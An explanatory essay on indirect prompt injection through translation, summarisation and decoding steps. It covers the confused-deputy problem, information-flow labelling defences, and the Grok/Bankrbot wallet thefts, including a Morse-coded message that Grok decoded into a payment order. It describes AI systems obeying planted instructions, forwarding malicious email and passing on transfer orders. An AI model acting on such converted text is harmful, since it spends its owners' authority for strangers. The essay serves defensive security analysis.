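# Helper Functions as a Route for Attack: How Translation, Summarisation and Other Conversions Turn Untrusted Text into Commands

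## How a helpful conversion becomes a command

A large language model is a program that continues text, and companies have built assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models. Much of what people ask these assistants to do is convert content, such as translating a Portuguese email into English, summarising a long web page in three sentences, transcribing a recording, or turning a plain question into a database query. Each of these conversions uses a helper function, a secondary ability of an AI system that converts one piece of content into another.

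A bad conversion mostly just confuses a person who reads the result. But the result may instead go to a program that can send money, send email or change a database. If a stranger wrote the original text, the result can be a command of the stranger's choosing, and the program carries it out with the authority of whoever owns the assistant.

### From text to action

A language model on its own can only write. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of planning a trip. A model alone writes the traveller a plan, while an agent also checks the weather, buys the tickets and books the hotel. The agent can do these things because of some fairly ordinary software around the model.

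That software runs a loop. The model's input contains the user's request and a developer's list of tools (outside functions, such as a mailbox or a payment service), with the form each tool's inputs must take. If the model's reply contains a tool request in that form, code outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then either requests another tool or writes its answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits the request and does not execute anything itself. In the weather example in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the model writes that it is 25 degrees in Paris only after the application sends it the tool definitions, the original question, its tool request and the tool's output together.

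The model's text controls the tools, so anyone who can influence that text can influence what the tools do. The code that runs the tools normally has no information about why the model wrote it.

Tool results also come back as text. In the sample code in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a tool's result arrives in a message with the role "user", inside a block labelled as a tool result. A stranger's web page can therefore enter the conversation in the same kind of message as the account holder's request, with a label to tell the two apart.

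Agents also pass text to each other. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a demonstration investment assistant out of three agents. A news agent searches the web and summarises what it finds, a stock agent can buy and sell shares, and an orchestration agent hands work to both and talks to the customer. One sample request asks for advice on rebalancing a portfolio based on market sentiment, which presumably means that a summary of strangers' web pages reaches the orchestration agent, which can pass work to the stock agent. A doctored news summary could therefore trigger a trade, but none of the nine attacks that Unit 42 ran on this assistant used that route.

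### Orders inside the material

Developers try to keep the user's request separate from everything else. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe a model's input as one continuous stream of tokens (word fragments), which tags divide into roles such as user, assistant and tool. The model should use material tagged as tool output but never follow instructions in it. Their experiments suggest that models judge a passage's role largely by how it sounds, so they tend to give text that reads like a user's request the authority of a user, whatever its tag.

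In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a passage from English into French. The passage contained an instruction to disregard the request and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. Goodside then put a warning before the passage that it might contain tricks, but GPT-3 still output the taunt. A day later, Willison (2022) collected these examples in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and proposed the name "prompt injection" for this weakness, by analogy with an older flaw called SQL injection.

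Programs query databases in a language called SQL. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a field such as the username box of a web page, and a careless program pastes it into a query, which the database then runs. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the username to the database separately, as data that it will never run. Willison at first hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for the text to be processed. By April 2023 he had concluded that this was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, on the current architecture. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A database treats data and instructions differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the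 text so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever completely fix the vulnerability.

Goodside was attacking his own session, so nobody else was harmed. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which someone other than the user plants the text. They called this indirect prompt injection, because the instructions sit in content the AI system reads, not in what its user types. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's system to approve the applicant for interview. The recruiter neither types nor sees anything unusual.

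Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on mock applications they had built. For Bing Chat, they hid instructions in a web page where visitors would not see them. One mock application could read email, look up the user's contacts and send messages. After reading an email that contained malicious instructions, the model forwarded them to other people in the address book. The researchers consider letting such a system process untrusted text to be much like letting it run a stranger's code.

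### The confused deputy

The other idea needed here comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. The operating system let the compiler write to files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive optional debugging output. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name along, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

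Hardy then asked who was to blame, and found no bug. The code that wrote debugging output to a file the customer chose was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. After that, the compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, but could not specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy also doubted that checking file names would help. Customers sometimes had good reason to name a file in another directory, the billing file was not the only sensitive one, and the rules for opening a file had already grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

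The term "confused deputy" still means a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf. Hardy's cure was to replace bare file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The customer would have had no capability for the billing file, so the trick would have failed. David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" with no equivalent cure, so designers should limit the damage. When a system calls tools based on a model's output, he advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to those tools.

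### Four parts, and a supplier's email

Conversion attacks combine the two ideas, and they have four parts:

1. An attacker writes some input.
2. A helper function converts it.
3. The output looks like the assistant's own work.
4. A downstream tool, meaning a program or a second AI agent that acts on the helper function's output, does what the output asks.

Little has to go wrong for a translation to become a command. Suppose an importing firm has an assistant that translates emails from foreign suppliers and saves the English text in its working notes. A developer has set the firm's payment tool to accept payment requests from those notes, reasoning that only the assistant writes there. An email in Portuguese then arrives under a regular supplier's name, asking the firm to pay its outstanding balance to a new bank account. The assistant translates the email accurately and saves the English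 text in its notes, where the payment tool finds the request and sends the money to the new account.

The sentence is ordinary invoice fraud, and criminals have long sent similar ones to human clerks. If the firm had no payment tool, a clerk would read the translation and might ring the supplier. The developer probably would not have let the payment tool take orders directly from incoming mail, since anyone can send mail. But the translation step moved the sentence from an untrusted place to one that the payment tool trusted. The tool could have checked a provenance label, which is a record kept outside the model of who could have influenced a piece of data, but this firm's notes contain only text.

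As at Tymshare, it is hard to find a faulty component. The translator did its job and the payment tool followed its rule. The trouble began when the developer let the assistant's notes trigger payments, on the assumption that only the assistant writes there. The assistant did type the notes, but their content came from someone else.

### Faithful, hijacked and delayed conversion

The supplier's email is a case of faithful conversion, in which the helper does its job correctly and its correct output is a command that a downstream tool executes. The model followed no instructions from the email, whereas most worry about prompt injection concerns models that follow instructions they should have ignored. A model with perfect resistance to injected instructions would therefore produce the same English sentence, and a translator that silently dropped requests for money would be useless to a firm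 that gets genuine ones. The thefts of 2025 and 2026 that involved the chatbot Grok and the payment agent Bankrbot also depended on a conversion step.

An early attempt at a defence shows the same thing. After the taunts, Goodside tried a prompt format that put the English text and the French translation in quotation marks. Brian Mastenbrook soon found a way round this format, but in Goodside's test, Willison reported, GPT-3 translated the order into French instead of obeying it. That is what a translation service should do, but the output would still be an order to a hypothetical second program that takes orders in French.

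In hijacked conversion, the helper obeys instructions in its input instead of only converting them. In Goodside's first experiment, for example, GPT-3 produced a taunt instead of a translation. In the importer's case, the email would directly tell the translator to add a payment request to the notes. A bilingual employee who compared the two texts would catch it, because the request would have no counterpart in the Portuguese. Here the model has plainly erred, so better training should reduce the problem, but it can't be relied on to eliminate it. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) quotes an October 2025 post in which Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described extensive testing and new training methods but still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

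In a delayed conversion, the system stores the helper's output, and a later step or session treats it as a command. Greshake and colleagues built a small version in 2023 by giving a GPT-4 chat application a simple store for notes. A planted instruction made the model save part of the attack there. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. The model then took in the stored text and was under the attacker's control again. The payload only made the model talk like a pirate, but they point out that it could have done more. In the importer's case, the translated request might stay in the notes for three weeks until the month-end payment run, when everyone may have forgotten the email.

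A delayed conversion can begin with a correct output or a corrupted one. In Greshake and colleagues' demonstration, the model first obeyed a planted instruction, whereas the translation that sits until the payment run contains no errors.

### Whose authority the attacker uses

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a model into giving answers that its makers have forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. Willison (2024) complained about this confusion. In his definitions, which the web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reprints, jailbreaking tries to get past the safety filters inside a model, while prompt injection targets an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. Ye and colleagues, however, count some jailbreaks as prompt injection, those in which a user's message imitates a more privileged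 source.

In practice, conversion attacks differ from jailbreaks in who gets hurt. A jailbreaker is the user and wants the answer. The importer's employees want nothing improper and may never see the sentence that cost them money. The attacker has no account on their system and doesn't need one, because the payment goes out under the firm's authority. A safety filter also has no forbidden content to find. Honest suppliers also write "Please pay the balance to our new account", and whether that request should trigger a payment depends on who wrote it and on what the firm has allowed that person to ask for.

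## Why conversion hides where a command came from

The importing firm with the fraudulent supplier's email could protect itself by filtering incoming mail for dangerous requests, or by recording where each piece of text came from and letting only some sources trigger a payment. A conversion step interferes with both defences. The filter reads the message before the assistant translates it, and the record of the sender is usually lost when the assistant writes the English text.

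### A filter in front of a translator

Suppose a filter F reads each incoming message x and either passes or blocks it. The helper function T then converts x into T(x), and the payment tool acts on the result. Let H be the set of commands that would harm the firm. The attacker needs a message x such that

F(x) = pass, and T(x) is in H.

Without a helper, T(x) is just x, and the filter F only has to recognise the members of H. A decent English filter could learn to stop requests to pay a new account. If a translator runs after F, F also has to stop every Portuguese message that the translator will turn into such a request.

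An assistant normally has many conversions, T₁ to Tₙ, so the attacker can choose any message from the set

A = { x : F(x) = pass, and Tᵢ(x) is in H for at least one i }.

If the developer adds another conversion and leaves F unchanged, A keeps all its messages and gains new ones, unless F already blocks everything that the new conversion would turn into a harmful command. Conversions also combine. Suppose an assistant reads twenty languages written in the Latin alphabet and can undo a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places. With 25 possible shifts, plus no shift, the assistant can recover one order from 20 × 26 = 520 different-looking messages. Rewording the order or changing the file format multiplies that number further.

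F could block whatever it can't read. That would stop the Portuguese fraud, but also all the genuine Portuguese mail that the firm wanted translated. Otherwise F has to convert x itself and inspect the result, so it must be as good at conversion as T.

The firm could use the same model for both jobs, and this is probably its best option for an input filter. But F must then produce the same conversion as T, and a model's output can vary between runs and depends on the rest of the conversation. If last week's email explained a cipher and today's uses it, an assistant that sees both can decode today's, but a filter that checks one email at a time can't. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) makes the same point about checks on tool calls, which are sound only to the extent that the checker and the program that runs the call interpret it the same way.

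Filters also tend to check one message at a time, while a summary can cover many. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user asks for the harmless-looking parts of a malicious program in separate conversations, then assembles them. A summariser could assemble the parts for an attacker. One email might mention a new account number and another might ask the firm to settle its balance, and the summary would combine them into a single payment request that F never checked.

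### What the impossibility proof assumes

Glukhov and colleagues go further and argue that some filters can't work even in principle. They studied a different situation, in which a company wants to stop its model from giving a user forbidden content. Their argument is about semantic filters, which judge what a text means rather than look for particular words or patterns.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what computers can decide. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. A filter that has to pass all harmless programs and block all harmful ones will therefore sometimes be wrong. The theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not technically apply to real ones.

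Their second result does hold for texts of limited length. The argument runs as follows:

1. Encrypting a forbidden text does not make it acceptable if the recipient can decrypt it.
2. The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes.
3. Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text p and forbidden text q, some reversible transformation turns q into p.
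4. The user may have asked for exactly that transformation, in which case p is q in disguise and the filter should have blocked it.
5. This is true of every permitted text, so a filter that doesn't know the user's code must either forbid everything or permit everything.

The second step is a strong assumption. Language models make mistakes when they carry out long mechanical procedures, although Glukhov and colleagues expect that a model with a code interpreter could meet it. The proof also requires that the filter never be wrong under any conceivable code, including one in which "good morning" stands for a page of instructions on tax fraud. It does not rule out filters that miss some attacks and make the rest difficult to carry out. It also does not cover filters that examine the model's internal state or see the input and output together.

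The more important limit for the importing firm is that the proof concerns filters on outputs, and F filters inputs. Glukhov and colleagues state that the proof does not establish the same impossibility for input filters. In their setting, the user may be the only one who knows the key to the code. In a conversion attack, the firm owns the helper that does the decoding, so it can run the helper and inspect the result. The proof therefore doesn't show that F must fail. Glukhov and colleagues also observe that when an input contains instructions for a computation, the only way to learn the outcome is to run the model, which supports the weaker claim that F has to do T's work.

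Moving the filter after the helper, so that it checks T(x) instead of x, closes the language gap if the downstream tool is a simple program that accepts commands in one fixed form. If the downstream tool is another agent that can translate and decode, the gap reappears one step later.

Glukhov and colleagues also suggest allowing only text that fits a short list of approved templates, without trying to judge its meaning. One of their sample templates for email summaries is a statement that a sender has sent a reminder about an invoice, with blanks for the sender, the invoice number and the due date. If something checks what goes into those blanks, this conversion would remove the fraudster's new account number, because the template has no blank for it. But the firm would also lose genuine changes of account and everything else that the list's author had not foreseen.

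Even a filter that processes the English translation perfectly can't distinguish the fraudster's request from an honest supplier's by its wording, so the firm needs to know who sent the request.

### The least trusted influence

Information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s, deals with this by labelling data and setting rules for how the labels pass from inputs to outputs. An integrity label records how much the system should trust a piece of data. The central rule is that an output is no more trusted than the least trusted input that influenced it.

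Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give a version of this rule for AI agents. They rank trust in four levels, with trusted constants at the top, then the user's instructions, then tool output, and external content at the bottom. When an agent combines two values with trust levels τ₁ and τ₂, the result has the trust level

τ = min(τ₁, τ₂),

and its list of sources contains the sources of both. Ordinary processing can therefore never raise trust or delete a source. A summary of nine internal memos and one stranger's web page gets the level of the web page.

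Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, points out that an attacker can influence which value is used even when every character in it comes from a trusted source. Suppose the fraudster's email contains no account number and only asks the firm to pay "our sister company, which is already in your system". The assistant looks up the sister company and copies the number from the firm's own records. Every digit came from a trusted file, but the email determined which number the assistant chose, so the account number is untrusted under Santos-Grueiro's rule.

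The rule also covers translations. The English text depends on both the Portuguese email, which supplies nearly all of its content, and the developer's instruction to translate it. Because the email is untrusted, the translation is untrusted too, even though the instruction is trusted.

### How agents launder text

Ordinary agents break this rule because they record who typed a text and forget who influenced it. The importer's notes are one example.

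Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, describe a general form of this mistake. A system launders a claim when it passes a weakly supported claim through a component and then treats it as strongly supported, although the component added no better reason to believe it. In their main example, an agent asks a second language model to assess a risk. The software wraps the second model as a tool, so the model's guess comes back as a tool result, and the agent treats it as an observation of the world, like a figure from a database.

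The paper also presents a "theorem of inevitable self-licensing", which assumes that a system treats model-written text and tool results as the same kind of statement, accepts any tool result as an observation, and lets model-written text affect how much standing it gives a statement. Under these assumptions, models will end up vouching for the claims of models, however good the models are. The assumptions already contain most of this conclusion, and the paper has no experiments, so the theorem is most useful as a precise description of a design error. It does not show how many deployed agents make that error.

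Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish semantic laundering from prompt injection because laundering needs no attacker. Applying their concept to attacks therefore extends it, and their remedy doesn't fit attacks quite as well as their diagnosis does. They propose sorting tools into those that observe the world, those that compute something from observations by fixed rules, and those that generate text, and refusing to count generated text as evidence. This would catch a translation by a language model. But a mailbox presumably counts as a tool that observes, and a program that decodes a standard file encoding as one that computes, so an attacker's encoded order could pass through both and come out as an observation. The firm needs to know who wrote the text, and classing tools by how they produce text doesn't establish that.

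They are also concerned with belief, but a payment needs permission. A supplier may really want its money sent to a new account without the firm having agreed to send it there. Santos-Grueiro's term "authority laundering" fits better. It means that a value that should only be evidence gains the power to choose, approve or trigger an action. In his example, a coding agent may use an automated test log to learn which file failed, but it should not run a command on the live database on the log's authority.

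The table follows the supplier's email through the firm twice, first as the firm built its system and then with labels.

| Step | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives in Portuguese | The mailbox contains a new text | The text gets the label "untrusted, outside sender" |
| The assistant reads it under a standing instruction to translate | The email and the instruction sit in one conversation | The instruction is trusted and the email is not |
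| The assistant writes the English version | The text now counts as the assistant's own | The email influenced the text, so the text is untrusted |
| The assistant saves the text in its notes | The notes contain a payment request and no record of who asked | The label goes into the notes with the text |
| The payment tool reads the notes | It finds a request in a place it trusts | It finds a request whose account number is untrusted |
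| The payment tool applies its rule | It pays the new account | It refuses and refers the request to a clerk |

The two columns contain the same English sentence. The check in the last row does not require understanding Portuguese or guessing about fraud. It would give the same result if the email had hijacked the translator and made it invent a payment request, because the email would still have influenced the output. A three-week delay does not change the result either, as long as the notes keep the label. Under Santos-Grueiro's design, the system does not act on stored text that has lost its label.

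The check would refuse an honest supplier's request as well, so the firm needs some way to let genuine ones through.

### Endorsement, and why a translation isn't one

An endorsement is an explicit decision to treat data from an untrusted source as trusted for a stated purpose. The clerk could ring the supplier on the number already in the firm's records and ask whether the account has changed. If the supplier confirms the change, the clerk marks the new account number as approved for payments to that supplier, but the rest of the email stays untrusted.

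Software can also endorse text, provided it does so narrowly. In Santos-Grueiro's scheme, a model may flag a string in a log as a possible file path. The string stays untrusted until ordinary code has put it in a standard form, checked it against the actual files and released it for one named field. It can't then be used to choose which tool to run. Fan and colleagues use certificates that name the check the value failed, the procedure that endorses it, the kinds of field in which it may appear and the highest trust it can reach. The certified value's original sources stay on record, so an investigator can still trace it to the email.

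A user can also endorse someone else's instructions in advance. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, require that every action trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, but they count "follow this recipe" as such an instruction. The recipe's author can then influence the agent's actions within the scope of the recipe.

A translation lets the firm read the email but does not check who sent it. A better translator only makes the English closer to the Portuguese, and the same email produces the same translation whether it came from the supplier or an impostor. A real endorsement has to be able to fail when the sender is an impostor, as the clerk's phone call would. Romanchuk and Bondar propose a similar test, under which a step strengthens a claim only if it adds a new observation or a rule that someone has independently verified.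 The phone call passes because it adds a new observation, while a translation adds neither an observation nor a verified rule.

An attacker's text helps to determine what a summary keeps. Summaries are still more tempting to trust, because choosing what to leave out takes something like judgement, and a reader may assume that whatever remains has been reviewed. The word "approved" in a summary of a discussion, for example, may come from a stranger's comment. Santos-Grueiro's design rejects that word in a field that records approval, and accepts only a reference that the software can look up in a trusted record of approvals.

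Converting text into a structured format also doesn't make it safe to act on. Santos-Grueiro compared designs on 192 test cases in which an agent reads text that an attacker can write. One design forced the model's output into a fixed structure with the right field names and data types. This kept the agent away from the malicious tool in every case, but the attacker's text still filled protected fields, and the system still carried out an unauthorised action every time. The results show that a correctly formatted request can still come from an attacker, but they are weak evidence of how often real attacks would succeed, because results this uniform probably reflect what each design permits.

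### The objection that everything becomes untrusted

The propagation rule only lowers trust, and an agent's work is mostly reading things that other people wrote. Once the model reads one web page or outside email, that text may influence everything it writes afterwards. A strict system would soon mark the whole conversation untrusted and refuse to do anything useful.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose user asks it to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. In a simple design where one label covers the whole conversation, a single untrusted email lowers the label's trust level, and the agent is no longer allowed to take consequential actions such as sending email to an outside address. Glukhov and colleagues reach a similar point by adapting Biba's 1977 model of integrity. In their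 version, a program may read only from sources at its own level of trust or above, so an assistant with authority to make payments could not open a supplier's email at all. They concede that such restrictions limit the framework's practical use on its own.

The usual reply is to keep a label for each value. Fan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. In an attack, the page supplies the recipient as well. Both calls contain untrusted text, so a check that makes one decision for the whole call must either block the legitimate email along with the attack or allow both. A check on each field can accept an untrusted body and refuse an untrusted recipient.

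The importer could use the same idea. The payment tool could take the invoice number from the email, look it up in the firm's ledger and pay the account on file for that supplier. The fraudster's account number would then have no effect, but the email would still trigger a payment, and a fraudster could use this to make the firm pay a genuine bill twice. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires separate authority for the event itself, so that untrusted text can't determine whether an action happens or how often.

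Keeping a separate label for each value is harder than it sounds. A language model reads its whole input at once, and nothing in its output shows which parts of the input influenced which word. If the input contains both the web page and the user's request when the model writes the recipient's address, a cautious system has to assume that the page influenced the address too, so every value ends up with the same label.

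Costa and colleagues avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The planner gets only a name that stands for the text, which it can pass to other tools without reading the text itself. It can have the emails summarised and sent to the manager this way, because the steps are the same whatever the emails contain. But if the request is to complete today's tasks from a to-do list, the planner can't choose its tools until something has read the list, and the result of that reading can influence the plan. Costa and colleagues suggest restricting the result to a narrow type, such as a yes or a no, rather than a free-form summary, so that a policy can endorse it.

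The alternative is to infer the labels afterwards by matching values to their likely sources. When Fan and colleagues supplied correct labels, their checks stopped every attack in a set of diagnostic tests and let every honest task through. With inferred labels on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, the three strongest models still let no attack through but completed only 38.1 to 46.4 per cent of the honest tasks. Models also fail at tasks for other reasons, so the labels may not account for all of the shortfall. In a separate test on 20 real tools, the inferred source was right 77.4 per cent of the time. The objection is therefore wrong about labels in principle, but it is still serious when software has to infer them.

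A label also can't settle what to do when the user wants untrusted text to influence the result. Qu and colleagues describe a paper-review agent that reads a manuscript claiming that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field. The claim contains no instruction, but it may still raise the score. They would require the agent's decision to stay the same when someone adds material irrelevant to the correct answer, and they find no existing defence that guarantees this. If the importer asks its assistant which of three suppliers made the best offer, the answer has to depend on the suppliers' emails. A label would correctly mark the recommendation as untrusted, but the firm would still have to decide whether to follow it.

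## The Grok and Bankrbot thefts, 2025 to 2026

A cryptocurrency company called Bankr made much the same mistake as the importing firm. Its payment bot on the social network X took orders from Grok, a chatbot that answers strangers in public. In March 2025 somebody exploited this connection to take about 4 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network. In May 2026 somebody took 3 billion units of a token called DRB, worth between $150,000 and $200,000, reportedly by asking Grok to decode a message in Morse code.

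### How Grok came to have a wallet

Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of X can tag it in a post, and it replies in public. Bankrbot is another automated account on X. A user can tag it and ask in plain language to swap one token for another, send funds or launch a new token, and Bankrbot carries out the transaction.

Bankr creates a cryptocurrency wallet for each X account when the account first interacts with Bankrbot. According to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025), Bankr does this through Privy, a service that connects X logins to wallets. Users can also manage their wallets on Bankr's website by signing in with X. The X account therefore serves as proof of identity. If a post from Alice's account asks for a transfer, Bankrbot takes the money from Alice's wallet.

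That rule is fairly reasonable for Alice, who decides what she posts, but Grok's posts depend on what strangers ask it. Grok's account still got a wallet on the same terms as Alice's, and Bankrbot treated Grok's public replies as spending orders. After the 2026 theft, Bankr said that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet" and that Bankr itself held no keys to it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes this statement and reports that, according to Bankr's pseudonymous founder, 0xDeployer, nobody at xAI administered the wallet. In practice, anyone who could get Grok to post the right sentence could spend from the wallet, which made Grok a confused deputy.

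### March 2025: a new token and 4 ETH

On 7 March 2025 a user asked Grok to suggest a name for a token that Bankrbot could launch. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankrbot issued the token on the Base blockchain, a shared public ledger of transactions. The Block says Bankrbot launched the token to comply with Grok's reply. In *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, Peaster (2025) writes that the user launched it after Grok supplied the name. Either way, Grok's wallet received the creator's share of the trading fees.

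The launch almost failed because Bankr at the time required an account to hold 5 million of Bankr's own tokens to launch anything, and Grok's wallet held too few. According to The Block, someone from the Bankrbot community sent Grok's wallet the missing tokens, and the launch went ahead. Anyone can send tokens to a public wallet address, so an outsider could give Grok's account new privileges by sending it a gift. Bankr later dropped this requirement, but most reports of the 2026 theft describe a similar gift.

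DRB reached a market value of $38 million within three days, by Peaster's figures, and users got Grok to name 16 more tokens. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that the team behind Base put the fees in Grok's wallet at over $200,000 early on, and that they had reached more than $500,000 by the time of the article.

Later on 7 March, a user prompted Grok to hand over about 4 ETH of these fees. Peaster mentions no translation or decoding, so this theft may have involved only a persuasive request. Grok still turned the user's request into a post of its own, which is a conversion only in a loose sense. The change of author was enough for the theft to work, because Bankrbot would presumably have looked for the money in the user's own wallet if the user had posted the order directly.

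Bankr's founder quickly announced that the bot would stop responding to Grok, and told The Block that "Grok was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet and safeguard its funds." The fees kept coming in, and by 14 March Peaster put the additional income at more than $600,000, so blocking Grok presumably protected a good deal of money.

### 4 May 2026: the Morse code post

The fullest account of the second theft is CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, which pieced the events together from posts on X and the transaction record. With details from other outlets, the reported sequence is as follows:

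1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr Club Membership NFT. An NFT is a unique token, which can serve as a membership card, and this one gave the wallet wider powers to transfer and swap tokens through Bankr.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code on X and asked Grok to translate it. The message may also have contained other formatting tricks.
3. Grok replied in public in plain English. Its reply tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send the tokens.
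4. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the owner of Grok's wallet and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address.

The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes of the transfer.

The evidence for these steps varies a lot in quality. The transfer is certain. Bankrbot announced it on X, and John, in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet*, gives its transaction identifier and block number, so anyone can look it up on the public ledger. Bankr confirmed in a statement that Grok issued the transfer instruction and attributed this to prompt injection. The evidence for the Morse code is the weakest, because the attacker's post is gone. CryptoSlate could not examine the post, and John reports that nobody recovered the exact text.

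Users later asked Grok what the message had said, and it gave them a version. MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K using Morse code* (2026), a repost of an article from the news site Cryptopolitan, prints this version with Grok's caveat that the wording was approximate. The version is weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible reconstruction from other people's posts about an event, and nobody has the original to compare it with.

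If Grok's version is roughly right, the decoded message already addressed Bankrbot and named the token and the amount, and Grok converted the text faithfully. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) adds that the attacker allegedly also asked Grok to relay the message to Bankrbot. If so, Grok did more than decode the message, but it still did what its user asked.

Most outlets, and Bankr, call the theft a prompt injection. The label fits somewhat awkwardly because the attacker was Grok's user at the time, whereas the attacks that Greshake and colleagues studied came from outsiders. As with the supplier's email, training the model to ignore instructions inside the text it translates might not have helped. Grok would have needed information that Bankrbot treated its replies as payment orders, or Bankrbot would have needed to treat those replies as untrusted text.

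### The block that Bankr lost

According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of Bankr's agent was hardcoded to ignore replies from Grok, to prevent one language model from passing injected instructions to another. Bankr's developers did not carry this block over when they rewrote the agent. CryptoSlate and BeInCrypto both report this explanation, and there is little reason to doubt it because it comes from Bankr and reflects badly on the company.

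Neither outlet says when the rewrite happened, so the gap may have been open for days or months before somebody used it. It isn't clear how the attacker learned of it. Anyone could have tested for it easily by getting Grok to tag Bankrbot with a harmless request and seeing whether Bankrbot answered.

Software teams fairly often lose protections in rewrites, particularly when the reason for a rule is recorded only in the old code. An automated test that posted an order as Grok and checked that Bankr's agent refused it would have caught the omission. Bankr could also have stored the restriction with the wallet instead of inside the agent, so that it would still have applied to a new agent.

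The block also applied only to Grok. It would not cover other automated accounts on X that reply to strangers, even though Bankr gives a wallet to every X account that interacts with its bot.

After the theft Bankr added a stronger block on Grok's account. It also pointed users to three other controls:

- A user can restrict an API key (a credential that lets the user's own software operate the wallet) to particular internet addresses.
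- A user can limit what an API key has permission to do.
- A user can switch off the execution of orders that arrive as replies on X.

BeInCrypto says Bankr "rolled out" these controls, while CryptoSlate says they were already available. CryptoSlate seems to be right about the API keys. Open Skill Index, a catalogue of add-ons for AI agents, has a copy of Bankr's documentation, apparently from before the theft, that lists restrictions on internet addresses and recipients. A copy of Bankr's safety guide, also apparently from before the theft, describes read-only keys that can check balances and prices but can't transfer anything.

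However, the API-key controls would not have stopped the attacker, who used no API key; the order arrived as a post on X. Only the third control applies to orders that arrive this way, and someone with authority over the wallet has to turn it on. An ordinary user can do so, but nobody was looking after Grok's wallet.

Bankr's support page *Protecting Your Account* lists stronger protections, which apply to a wallet however an order reaches it. By default, Bankr limits each transaction, and the total over any 24 hours, to $500. Even at the lowest estimate of its value, the DRB transfer was 300 times that limit. The page does not say when Bankr introduced the limits. If they were in force on 4 May, they should have stopped the transfer, so either they came later or something exempted Grok's wallet. Users can also restrict a wallet to a list of permitted recipients, but this setting is off by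 default.

### What the accounts disagree about

Reports value the stolen tokens at about $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto gives both roughly $150,000 and nearly $174,000, CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, and the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an automatically generated entry in an AI incident monitor, gives $150,000 to $200,000. All of them report that 3 billion tokens were stolen, so they differ only on the price. MEXC describes trading in DRB as extremely thin and reports that the price crashed after the attacker sold. In a market like that, 3 billion tokens multiplied by the last quoted price can be well above what a seller receives. No outlet gives the attacker's proceeds, which would be a better measure of the theft.

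The second disagreement is over whether the attacker gave the membership NFT to Grok's wallet. BeInCrypto, MEXC, John and AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* all report that the attacker did. CryptoSlate writes only that the attacker identified an NFT in the wallet before the theft. The four matching reports may not be independent, because John takes this account from a user on X called Jeremybtc, and the others may have read the same posts. The public ledger should show who sent the NFT and when, but none of these outlets cites that transaction.

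If the NFT was already in the wallet, the attacker only exploited the link between the bots. If the attacker sent it, Bankr made a second mistake by letting a stranger expand the powers of someone else's wallet without the owner's agreement. The gift of Bankr tokens in March 2025 makes the second version plausible, since Bankr was already tying permissions to what a wallet held. The attacker may then have supplied both the permission and the command, whereas in Hardy's story Tymshare gave the compiler its dangerous permission.

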